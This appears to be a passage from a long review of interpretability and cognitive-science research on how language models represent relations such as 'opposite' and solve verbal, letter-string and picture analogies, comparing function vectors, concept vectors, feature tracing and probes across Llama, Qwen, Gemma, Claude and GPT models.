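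The function vectors grouped the prompts by format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine of 0.90. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The grouping remained when the model had to write out the chosen word, so it did not arise simply because multiple-choice answers are letters.

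To find more abstract activity, Opiełka and colleagues selected heads by similarity analysis instead of causal effect. For each head, they calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They marked each pair 1 if the prompts showed the same relation and 0 if not, regardless of format. They then measured the rank correlation between the marks and the cosines. A high correlation means prompts with the same relation produce the most similar outputs. An invented example with four prompts shows how the score separates two kinds of head.

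| Pair of prompts | Same relation? | Cosine in head A | Cosine in head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites, open-ended and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plurals, open-ended and multiple-choice | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Opposites and plurals, both open-ended | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Opposites and plurals, both multiple-choice | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Open-ended opposites, multiple-choice plurals | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
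| Multiple-choice opposites, open-ended plurals | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| **Rank correlation with the marks** | | **0.83** | **0** |

Head A gets the highest score possible here because it groups prompts by relation, while Head B gets zero because it groups them by format. Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to make concept vectors.

Concept vectors were bound to group the prompts by relation better than function vectors did, because their heads were chosen for doing so. They still weren't perfectly abstract. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.55. The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, which is more informative than the difference in grouping. The table gives the number of heads that both methods ranked near the top, and its last column gives the number that two random selections of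 100 heads would be expected to share.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The strongest heads of the two kinds are clearly different. Lower in the rankings, the two kinds overlap several times as much as expected by chance, perhaps partly because both tend to lie in the same layers. However, few of these lower-ranked heads had any measurable causal effect.

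### What is the opposite of "salty"?

Opiełka and colleagues then tested how the vectors affect the model's output. They wrote ambiguous prompts, each with three examples of one relation, two examples of translation into French, and then a new word. In one prompt, the first relation was "opposite" and the new word was "salty". Before any vector was added, Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49 percent of the probability to the start of the French translation and 2 percent to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors taken from each of the three formats and recorded which tokens gained most.

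| Format the vector came from | Function vector (gain in percentage points) | Concept vector (gain in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16 | sweet +49, fresh +8 |
| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27 | sweet +54, fresh +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12 |

The function vector from English questions promoted "sweet" more strongly than the concept vector did. The function vector from French questions promoted "su" and "dou", which begin the French words for sweet, *sucré* and *doux*, and the one from multiple-choice questions promoted an opening bracket, because their answers look like "(d)". The concept vectors promoted "sweet" for all three kinds of question.

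This is a single prompt, but the averages show the same trade-off between strength and stability. Function vectors generally raised the probability of the right answer more when they came from the same format as the test. They often lost their effect when they came from another format, especially multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less with the source. In all four models, adding concept vectors from different formats produced more similar probabilities than adding function vectors from different formats.

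A further test used Spanish prompts, with translation into English as the competing task. Concept vectors from English antonym questions pushed the model towards the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vectors therefore strengthen an antonym relation that is not specific to English, and the prompt determines the language of the answer.

### Why the abstract vectors have little effect on their own

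Concept vectors can strengthen a relation that competes with another, but they only work if the prompt already contains the relation. In an earlier study of the two Llama models, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) added vectors to prompts with no examples. Function vectors produced correct answers about 50 percent of the time in the smaller model and 58 percent in the larger, compared with 14 and 2 percent for concept vectors. The 2026 study also found that concept vectors had almost no effect without examples.

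The original patching procedure may favour heads tied to a format, because it takes a head's average output from prompts in the same format as the test. Opiełka and colleagues therefore repeated it across formats in Llama 3.1 70B, for example by moving activity from French questions into English ones. In each of the six combinations of formats, one to four of the five most influential heads were also among the top five function-vector heads, and none were among the top five concept-vector heads.

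So the models have abstract codes for relations, but those codes are not the main cause of the behaviour tested. This conclusion has two weak points. Patching replaces one head at a time, so it can miss a group of heads that can stand in for one another. And when activity from open-ended questions was patched into multiple-choice ones, even the most influential head raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.01 or 0.02, too little to reveal much about which heads matter.

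In the opposite direction, from multiple choice into English open-ended questions, the largest effect was 0.23. The activity must therefore share something useful across formats, even though the function vectors are nearly at right angles. Both can be true if the shared part is small compared with the rest. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same first entry, but their cosine is 0.1. A function vector could contain an abstract component for "opposite" that a comparison of whole vectors would hardly detect.

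Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for why a model has both kinds of head. The concept heads may recognize the relation, and the function-vector heads may then carry it out. Alternatively, the concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. The earlier study gives some support to the idea that concept heads recognize the relation, since the larger Llama model often had the right concept vector while giving a wrong answer. In that study, concept vectors also became more consistent across formats as the prompt gained examples, and accuracy rose with this consistency until about five examples. Removing all the concept heads at once would help decide between the explanations, because the function vectors should get worse if the concept heads recognize relations for the function-vector heads.

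### "Previous" and "next"

The 2025 study also looked for abstract codes for "previous" and "next" but did not find them. It presented each relation in three ways. In one, the model had to continue familiar lists, so the answer to "Monday" was "Tuesday". In the others, the prompt was a row of letters or words mixed with dots and a star, and the model had to pick out the letter or word just before or after the star.

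The best head had a similarity score of 0.75 for verbal relations such as "opposite", but no head scored above 0.16 for "previous" and "next". The activity clustered by the kind of list or by whether the prompts contained letters or words. Llama 3.1 70B still got 98 percent of the familiar lists and 62 percent of the rows with a star right, so it could often apply the relations without a common code for them.

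Opiełka and colleagues connect this to poor generalization. They gave the same model an alphabet and asked it to solve puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" It got 35 percent right with the normal alphabet, 10 percent when they shuffled two letters and none when they shuffled ten. The connection is plausible, but they did not show that the missing code caused the failures.

The comparison with verbal relations isn't quite fair, either. English and French antonym questions require the same kind of knowledge, but recalling the day after Monday and finding the word after a star are different tasks whose descriptions happen to share a word. The analysis also compares vectors only by their cosines, so it would miss a code with a more complicated shape. For example, it would not detect "next" if the model applied it as a rotation within each list, with each rotation in different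 dimensions.

### "Opposite of small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, an abstract representation of "opposite" drove its answers. To trace how the model answered, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is made of 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment and many of which have a recognizable meaning.

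The calculation can be divided into three parts: the operation (opposite), the word it applies to (small) and the language. Features for the operation and the word were largely the same in all three prompts, as were features for the idea of largeness in the answer. Other features tracked the language, partly by responding to its quotation marks, and helped produce the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 of the 27 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three prompts.

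Lindsey and colleagues then changed each part separately in Claude itself:

- **Operation.** They suppressed the features for "opposite" and activated features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Word.** They replaced the features for small size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
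- **Language.** They replaced the early features that identify the language. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

The features for "opposite" become active at the last position, in the middle layers, just before the model answers. Lindsey and colleagues note that these features can be understood as a function vector. Their result need not conflict with the finding that function vectors depend on format, because they changed only the language, whereas the largest differences in the Opiełka studies were between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The 2025 study even found that function vectors for open-ended questions grouped by relation across languages. The methods also differ, and tracing individual features can isolate a shared component that a sum of whole head outputs would hide.

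In the intervention on the operation, the synonym features took over only at about four times their normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues used six times. Opiełka and colleagues likewise multiplied their vectors by 10 or 15 for steering in 2026. These experiments show that later layers can respond to an abstract code, but they are weaker evidence that the code has this much influence in normal use. The features for "opposite" also appear to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the tracing method cannot follow. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

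### Other languages and larger models

Several later studies also found that changing the language alters these representations less than changing the type of question does. Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, made function vectors from examples of translation from English into one language, such as Spanish. Adding such a vector raised the correct translation in the model's ranking of possible next tokens in all ten languages tested, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Of the 10 most influential heads, 6 to 8 were the same for different target languages.

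The vector thus seems to represent "translate" more than "translate into Spanish". Opiełka and colleagues found a similar effect by accident, when function vectors from Spanish questions promoted French words almost as much as vectors from French questions did. However, Laiyk and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. In their measure, a rise in an answer's rank from 10,000 to 5,000 also counts as a large improvement, even though the model would still not give that answer.

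*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors for recognizing emotions in Qwen3-8B also pointed in very similar directions across five languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports shared features for grammatical concepts in two models of about the same size. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages and found highly similar features across languages.

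Larger models appear to share more features between languages. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and their translations, and found the most overlap in the middle layers. According to Anthropic, the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially clear for languages that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a preliminary follow-up, reported that the last sentences of translated paragraphs shared more features than the first sentences. Longer context may help the model form a representation that depends less on the language.

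There is much less evidence on whether larger models also represent different question types more similarly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had just as little overlap between its strongest concept heads and function-vector heads as the 8-billion-parameter one. Function vectors also don't work equally well in every newer model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted them from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but adding them did not get the Gemma 3 models to perform a task without examples. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may organize relations differently.

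### What each view can take from this

On the distributed view, a relation should produce similar patterns that shift with context, and concept vectors fit that well. In the 2025 study, concept vectors for the same relation had an average cosine of about 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors, which drive the answers, fit the view less well. If similar patterns have similar effects, two ways of asking for an opposite should produce similar patterns, but the function vectors are almost unrelated across question types. A supporter of the view could reply that writing a word and choosing an option are different actions, so the patterns that produce them should differ.

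Adding one direction can make a model search for an opposite in whatever language the prompt uses, which gives the geometric view some support. But that direction selects a process, so it isn't the offset from one word to another that the parallelogram rule requires. The results for "previous" and "next" also suggest that some relations have no single direction, even when the model can apply them.

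The symbolic view requires parts that stay the same wherever they occur and that explain what the thinker can do. Function vectors explain much of what the models do in these tasks, but they change with the format. Concept vectors vary less with format but explain less of what the models do. The features for "opposite" in Claude come closer to meeting both requirements, though only across languages and for a few simple prompts.

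Those features are also the best evidence here for the combined view, because researchers could change the operation, the word and the language one at a time, as one would change the parts of a symbolic expression. Function vectors are a reason for caution about that view, because they change so much between question types. Yang and colleagues tested their symbolic induction heads, which are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, on new tokens in prompts of the same kind. The variables they found may therefore hold across tokens but still depend on the prompt format.

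## Whether models use these representations to solve analogies

A relation can be readable in a model's activity without contributing much to the answer, as with concept vectors. Experiments that change the activity show that a vector for a relation can be enough to produce the right answer. The evidence that models normally solve analogies this way is weaker, and most of it comes from small models.

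### From Poland to Warsaw

Some of the earliest evidence came from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They showed language models a question and answer about the capital of France, then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the running vector at the end of the prompt to find the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the top word was "Poland" until layer 19, where it became "Warsaw". The feed-forward block in that layer made the change by adding a vector to the running vector.

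They then moved this vector into a text unrelated to capitals. The text repeated the phrase "table mug free China" several times and stopped just before the last "China", which led the model to predict "China". When they replaced the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the vector from the Poland question, the model predicted "Beijing" instead. Across 248 countries and territories, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th to about 3rd in the model's ranking of possible next words, and came first 21.3 percent of the time. A vector for capitalizing words put the right word first 53.5 percent of the time, and one for past tenses did so 7.8 percent of the time.

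This is causal evidence, and because the vector came from the model's normal calculation, it supports the geometric view better than an offset that a researcher calculates from embeddings. But the intervention was stronger than the process it imitated, because it inserted the vector at six layers when a single layer had originally produced it. With capitals, the intervention had no real effect in about 37 percent of cases. The original questions also named the relation, whereas in an analogy the model has to infer it from a pair of words.

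Merullo and colleagues found this mechanism only for one-to-one relations, as the algebra of offsets would suggest. In the larger GPT-J, the vector for capitalizing words still worked well, but the other two had weaker effects.

The mechanism also seems specific to recall. When the prompt stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" became the top word without "Poland" appearing first. In another test, the model had to name the colour of an object described in the prompt. It could copy the colour word when the example answer was "silver", but had to capitalize it when the example answer was "Silver". Removing 24 feed-forward blocks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, cut accuracy to 1 percent when it had to capitalize, but lowered it by only 17 percent when it could copy. A model that completes "iac ilege iac" patterns by copying a token may therefore not need this kind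 of addition.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) asked why the parallelogram rule often works badly on a transformer's activity. They suspected that a word's vector contains too much besides the word's meaning, such as its spelling. In Llama 2 7B, they found 80 attention heads that copy word meanings and summed the matrices that determine what each head extracts from a vector. Multiplying the activity vectors by this sum raised the rule's accuracy from 47 to 80 percent on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Heads that copy exact tokens worked better for changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding".

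This test avoids the main flaw in the usual word2vec scoring because the possible answers included the question's own words, although the program chose only among words from the same task. The result may help explain why Liu and colleagues found so little sign of useful parallelograms in models' whole activity vectors. However, Feucht and colleagues did not test whether changing the activity changed the model's answers. They showed that attention heads could read a parallelogram from the activity, but not that the model completes one.

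### Supplying the relation from outside

Researchers can also build a vector for the relation themselves and give it to the model. In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) did this for analogies whose relations were not in their training set. They started with vectors for 118 relations and improved each one by training it on a few word pairs, leaving the model's weights unchanged.

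To solve "nose is to scent as antenna is to ____", their method first adds each of the 118 vectors in turn to the model's activity while the model processes "nose", and records the probability of "scent". It then mixes all the vectors, giving more weight to the relations that make "scent" likely. A further step, trained on 2,430 analogies, adjusts the weights. Finally, the method adds the mixture to the activity as the model completes "antenna".

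The mixture helped most with analogies between distant subjects, such as "blindness is to sight as poverty is to wealth". Llama 3.1 8B had the right word among its top five answers for 57.5 percent of 40 such problems, and the mixture raised this by 16.5 percentage points. On 374 analogies in the style of the American SAT exam, accuracy rose by 6.1 percentage points from 52.7 percent. Results for closer analogies, such as "blindness is to sight as deafness is to hearing", did not change substantially.

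The gain on distant analogies is only six or seven problems, but GPT-2 and Llama 2 improved by similar amounts. The improvement shows that these models could often find the answer once they had a good vector for the relation, but not that they build such a vector when they solve an analogy unaided, because Kang and colleagues trained the vectors to produce correct answers. If anything, it suggests that the models' own representation of the relation was missing or too weak to produce the answer.

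### When a model knows both facts but fails the analogy

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for where an unaided model goes wrong. One of their analogies is "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to ____", where the answer is George Orwell. They call the word "as" the link because it joins the two pairs.

A wrong answer might simply mean that the model doesn't know who wrote *1984*. A right answer might mean that "1984" makes it think of Orwell whatever the question. To exclude both, they built 50,000 analogies from a database of facts, leaving out relations that have several answers or change over time, and applied two filters to each model:

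- **Missing knowledge.** The model had to complete both "The author of Persuasion is" and "The author of 1984 is" correctly. Otherwise they dropped the analogy.
- **Shortcuts.** They also dropped the analogy if the model answered "George Orwell" to "1984 is to", or to the full question with "Jane Austen" deleted.

Between 1,733 and 2,600 analogies remained for each model. Qwen 2.5 14B solved 57 percent of them, Llama 2 13B 47 percent and Gemma 7B 43 percent. These figures understate the models' ordinary accuracy, because the second filter removed problems they could answer by association. Still, the models failed about half of the remaining problems when they could recall both facts.

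Lee and colleagues studied 500 analogies that each model solved and 500 that it failed. They first blocked attention from the last position in the prompt to one earlier position at a time, over a band covering a fifth of the layers. They measured how much accuracy fell on the solved analogies and how often the output changed on the failed ones. The table shows the pattern for Qwen 2.5.

| Position blocked | Effect on the answer |
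|---|---|
| "Persuasion" | Little effect |
| "Jane Austen" | Large effect, mainly in the middle to upper layers |
| "as" | Strong effect on failed analogies, in the early to middle layers |
| "1984" | Large effect, in slightly later layers than for "Jane Austen" |

Because this is an intervention, it shows that the model uses information at "Jane Austen" and "1984", but not what that information is. "Persuasion" may matter despite its small effect, because earlier attention heads may already have copied the relevant information about the title to "Jane Austen". The contrast at "as" is also hard to interpret, since any change in the answer's wording counts when the model failed the analogy, but the answer must become wrong when the model solved it.

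### Reading the relation

To find out what the activity at these positions contained, Lee and colleagues used the model to describe its own vectors. They saved the vector at "Jane Austen" and inserted it at x in a new prompt, which began with examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to x". If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. They used a different prompt to test for facts about Austen herself, and counted the test as a success if the model's description mentioned at least one person, place or thing closely associated with her.

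Facts about the individual items were readable up to the middle and upper layers whether or not the model solved the analogy. The relation was readable much less often when the model failed. In solved analogies, the relation remained readable at "1984" into the upper layers, where blocking that position also affected the answer.

The difference is good evidence that failed analogies have a weaker representation of the relation, but the method can't show where the relation came from. The new prompt contains "Persuasion", and the inserted vector may contain everything the model knows about Jane Austen. The model could therefore work out "author of" from the two while answering the new prompt, even if the vector contained no relation. The same problem applies to the vector at "1984", because the prompt for it included "George Orwell". This explanation doesn't easily account for why the readout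 differs between solved and failed analogies when facts about the items are equally readable in both, although the test for those facts was lenient.

### Repairing wrong answers

If a model fails an analogy because it extracted the relation badly from the first pair, a better first pair should help. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing the first pair in failed analogies with one from a solved analogy that had the same relation. For instance, if a model had failed on "1984" after seeing one book and its author, they tried another book and author.

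Where this didn't work, they copied the vector at the second item, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as". This patches between two positions in the same prompt instead of between two runs. They tried every combination of source and target layers.

| Model | Errors corrected by a new first pair | Remaining errors corrected by patching | Corrected in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 32.3% | 25.9% | 49.8% |
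| Qwen 2.5 14B | 35.6% | 30.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have separate difficulties extracting the relation and applying it to the second pair. They say people find the relation hard to extract but fairly easy to apply. Patching worked best when the vector came from the lower or middle layers of the second item and went into the early layers of "as", which would let later layers use it.

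The swap used only three relations: the author of a book, the composer of a piece and the official language of a place. It also didn't test first pairs taken from analogies the model had failed. Those pairs might correct some errors too, just by changing the prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on having a pair from which the model can extract the relation well.

The patching figures are for the best of the 1,600 combinations of Llama 2 13B's 40 layers, so they will be higher than the same combination would achieve on new problems. The vector at "Jane Austen" also contains facts about Austen, and the experiment doesn't separate these from any relation it contains. Patching a vector for an author into an analogy about composers would help show which part matters. The repairs are therefore causal evidence that information from the first pair can change a wrong answer, but only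 suggestive evidence that the useful information is an abstract relation.

### Matching two stories

Proportional analogies don't require a model to match two whole situations, so Lee and colleagues also used short stories. Each of 360 questions had a source story, an analogous story that shared few words with it, and a distractor that used similar nouns but was not analogous. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the analogous story with the options in both orders. Gemma 2 9B got 61 percent right, Qwen 2.5 14B 55 percent and Llama 2 13B 42 percent. Choosing at random each time would give 25 percent.

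They then trained probes to tell whether a source story was paired with its analogue or with the distractor. Each probe used the activity of one attention head at the end of the two stories. In Qwen 2.5, the probes in layers 20 to 30 averaged 82.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They interpret this as a representation of analogical structure that develops in the middle layers. But the distractors shared nouns with the source and the analogues mostly did not, so a probe could do well just by detecting shared words. A fairer test would include stories that are neither analogous to the source nor similar to it in wording.

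Their other measure, the mutual alignment score, looks at how individual tokens in the two stories correspond. The calculation at each layer is:

1. Scale the vector of every token to length 1.
2. Calculate the cosine between each token in one story and each token in the other.
3. For each token in the first story, find the most similar token in the second. Count the two as a match only if the first token is also the most similar one to the second.
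4. Divide the number of matches by the number of tokens in the shorter story.

One of their examples matches "water" with "air" and "house" with "lungs". The cosines below and the third word in each story are invented.

| | air | lungs | windpipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | **0.7** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| house | 0.5 | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| pipe | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

"Water" and "air" are most similar to each other, as are "house" and "lungs". "Pipe" is also most similar to "air", but "air" is more similar to "water", so "pipe" has no match and the score is 2/3.

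When Qwen 2.5 chose the right story, the source had a higher alignment score with the analogue than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When it chose wrongly, the source aligned better with the distractor at most layers. So models that succeed seem to give corresponding items similar vectors, as the distributed view predicts.

However, the score is a weak test of structural alignment because it doesn't measure how the tokens within each story are related. Unlike matches in the Structure-Mapping Engine, the score doesn't depend on whether matching items play the same role, so "water" could match "air" even if they did different things in their stories. Common words such as "the" might also match each other. Lee and colleagues also didn't change the alignment to see whether the model's answer changed, so the model could be using the alignment, or both the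 alignment and the answer could depend on something else.

### When a probe finds more than the model can report

Researchers can also check whether a model uses what a probe can read by comparing the probe's results with the model's own answers. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two kinds of parallel. In the narrative task, stories were analogous if they illustrated the same proverb, such as "that which does not kill us makes us stronger". In the rhetorical task, the models had to find phrases with parallel form in Latin sermons by Augustine, such as those meaning "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened".

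Both tasks required ranking candidates by how well they paralleled a given passage. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if all the true parallels come first.

| Method | Rhetorical parallels | Narrative analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Llama 8B, asked directly | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.90 | 0.82 |
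| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distance between phrases alone | 0.98 | not tested |

The last row of the table casts doubt on McGovern and colleagues' conclusion that the small Llama model represents rhetorical structure but can't use it when asked. Parallel phrases in the sermons tend to be close together, and a program that used only the distance between phrases did better than the probe. The probe worked on vectors computed from the entire sermon, which could reveal how close two phrases were. The researchers shuffled the candidates to remove such clues when they asked the models directly. The probe and the model may have been solving different problems, so the gap between their results doesn't establish that the model had knowledge it couldn't use.

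The agreement on narrative analogies is not very informative either. When asked directly, the two Llama models ranked a true analogue above a false one only 49 and 45 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The probe scored only slightly higher than the 0.32 from simple cosine similarity. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did far better, but the researchers could not probe them because their weights are not public.

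An experiment can change a model's activity without testing its behaviour. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained probes to tell whether two words were synonyms, opposites or unrelated, or whether the first was a more general or more specific term than the second. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe recognized 98 percent of opposites and 74 percent of synonyms. They then split the activity into separate features, chose those with the most weight in a probe, and added or removed them.

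This reliably changed the probe's output in Llama 3.1. But Diera and Scherp had picked the features because the probe relied on them, so the change was to be expected. They note that they measured effects on the probe, not on the words the model produces. Their results therefore show how the relations are laid out in the activity, but not whether the model uses them to answer anything.

### Newer models

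These studies examined the internals of models that are small by current standards and all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-2 is from 2019. The models Lee and colleagues studied are from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters.

At least one study has run a causal test on newer models, though with pictures instead of words. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) adapts a task that psychologists use with children and apes. A model sees two sample pictures with the same made-up name. One might show three circles in the order small, large, small, and the other three triangles in the same order. The model then has to choose which of two new pictures shares the name. The first shows new shapes, such as squares, in the same order as the samples. The second reuses objects from the samples but breaks the pattern. A model that matches relations should choose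 the first picture, while one that matches objects should choose the second.

Similarity analysis showed that the early layers of Qwen3.5 4B and 9B gave similar vectors to pictures with the same objects, while later layers gave similar vectors to pictures with the same pattern. The change came about 45 percent of the way through the 4B model and 30 percent of the way through the 9B model. It never occurred in the smallest Qwen3.5, with 0.8 billion parameters, which chose between the two pictures at random.

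Minegishi and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible in Gemma 4 26B. They copied the heads' activity from a prompt where picture B was the relational match into a prompt where picture A was the match, and measured how far the answer moved from A towards B. A few heads produced most of the effect. They then set the outputs of the strongest heads to zero and tested the model both with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning.

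| Heads removed | Relational choices, direct answer | Relational choices, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Strongest | 86.7% | 100% |
| Three strongest | 50% | 100% |

Direct answers clearly depended on these heads, since 50 percent is chance. It is less clear that the heads represent the relation. The two prompts used for patching also differed in the correct letter, so a head that only carried the chosen letter to the output would have stood out too. The strongest head is in layer 28 of 30, where a model might well be carrying its chosen letter to the output.

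A further test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Removing the same three heads also hurt the model's performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require it to infer a rule from coloured grids and produce a new grid rather than choose a letter. Performance fell more than when the researchers removed three random heads, and the same was true of the corresponding heads in Gemma 4 31B.

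The last column of the table matters most for current models, which often reason in text before they answer. Once Gemma 4 has written that both samples follow the pattern small, large, small, it can compare each new picture with that description. The relation is then in the text as well as in the activity, and the model can reach the right answer without the heads it needs to answer directly. Minegishi and colleagues did not trace how the model does this.

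## Whether models solve analogies built from unfamiliar material

If a model solves analogies only because similar concepts have similar vectors, it should do worse when the material is unfamiliar. In an invented alphabet, for example, training has given the model no reason to connect one letter with the next. A model that represents the rule separately from the letters should still be able to apply it. Researchers have run tests of this kind since 2023. The dispute over what the early scores measured also affects how to interpret the much higher scores of 2026.

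### GPT-3 and the students

The dispute began when Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. One of their four tasks was the letter-string analogy, which Douglas Hofstadter devised in the 1980s to study analogy with very little background knowledge:

- a b c d → a b c e
- i j k l → ?

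The last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so most people answer i j k m. In harder versions, the second string is of a different kind from the first, such as a backwards sequence (l k j i) or a series of words (cold, cool, warm).

The other tasks were verbal analogies, short stories and "digit matrices", which are grids of numbers with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues invented the matrices for the study, so GPT-3's training data could not have included them.

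GPT-3's odds of solving a letter-string problem were 1.76 times the students', and its odds of completing a matrix were 1.88 times theirs, although the best student solved every matrix. It matched or beat people on three of four sets of verbal analogies. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of letter string, and their accuracies had a correlation of 0.7. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve analogies without training on them. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the matrix effects from *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with the open model Mixtral-8x7B.

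The students did clearly better than GPT-3 on the stories. Each problem had a source story and two candidates, only one of which had the same pattern of cause and effect as the source. When the candidates came from a different domain than the source, GPT-3's choices were not significantly better than guessing.

Another trial suggested that a model can find an analogy and still fail to use it. GPT-3 was given a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, then asked how to move gumballs between bowls using household objects. It matched the parts of the two situations correctly but proposed solutions that made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attributed this failure to GPT-3's poor understanding of physics. They later defended GPT-4 in a similar way, attributing its errors to difficulty with counting.

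### The same puzzle in a scrambled alphabet

The ordinary alphabet is everywhere in training text, so a model might complete i j k with m by imitating familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore scrambled the alphabet. Here is a problem in their version:

- alphabet: x y l k w b f z t n, then ten other letters, then p d i c s e
- b f z t → b f z n
- p d i c → ?

The rule is the same, but in this alphabet n comes after t and s comes after c, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would write p d i d.

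Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea more systematically. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to three GPT models and about 260 people. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 percent right, GPT-3 49 percent and GPT-4 45 percent. People did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell in the unfamiliar ones, most of all with symbols. But people's accuracy also dropped substantially when a problem combined symbols with another change, such as a reversed string.

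Lewis and Mitchell also altered the matrices and the stories:

| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, last cell missing | 72% | 81% |
| Matrix, any cell missing | 77% | 48% |
| Matrix, symbols in place of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Story, correct candidate listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Story, correct candidate listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Story, correct candidate reworded (both orders) | 70% | 72% |

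Unfamiliar material alone doesn't explain the failures on the matrices. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, but moving the gap cut GPT-4's accuracy by 33 percentage points, although the digits and rules were as familiar as before. The story results are less certain because there were only 18 stories, so the effect of order amounts to five answers.

### Counting, or finding the relation

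Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting. They argued that a model has to turn both letters into positions in the list to see how far t is from n, and that language models were bad at this. GPT-4 was right only 10.8 percent of the time when asked directly for the interval between two letters at most two places apart.

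They then let GPT-4 write and run code. On the problem above, the code would replace the letters with their positions:

- 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10
- 21 22 23 24 → 21 22 23 25

GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 percent of the problems. When it could use code, it did about as well as the people tested. When it was told not to use code, its accuracy was 22.5 percent, so the code caused the improvement. Letting GPT-4 reason in words also helped, but less.

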